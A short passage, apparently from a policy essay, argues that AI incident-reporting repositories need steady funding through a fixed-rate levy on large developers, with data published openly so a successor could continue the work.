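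All of this would take years of steady work, which AI repositories cannot count on. CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* describes the existing databases as reliant on volunteers and irregular donations, and the two AHRQ repositories closed when their federal money ended. A levy on large developers, similar to the dues nuclear operators pay, would be more dependable. To limit the payers' influence, the law could fix the rate and give companies no say in choosing reviewers. The repository's operator should also have to publish its data regularly in a form others can copy, so a successor could carry on if the money stopped.
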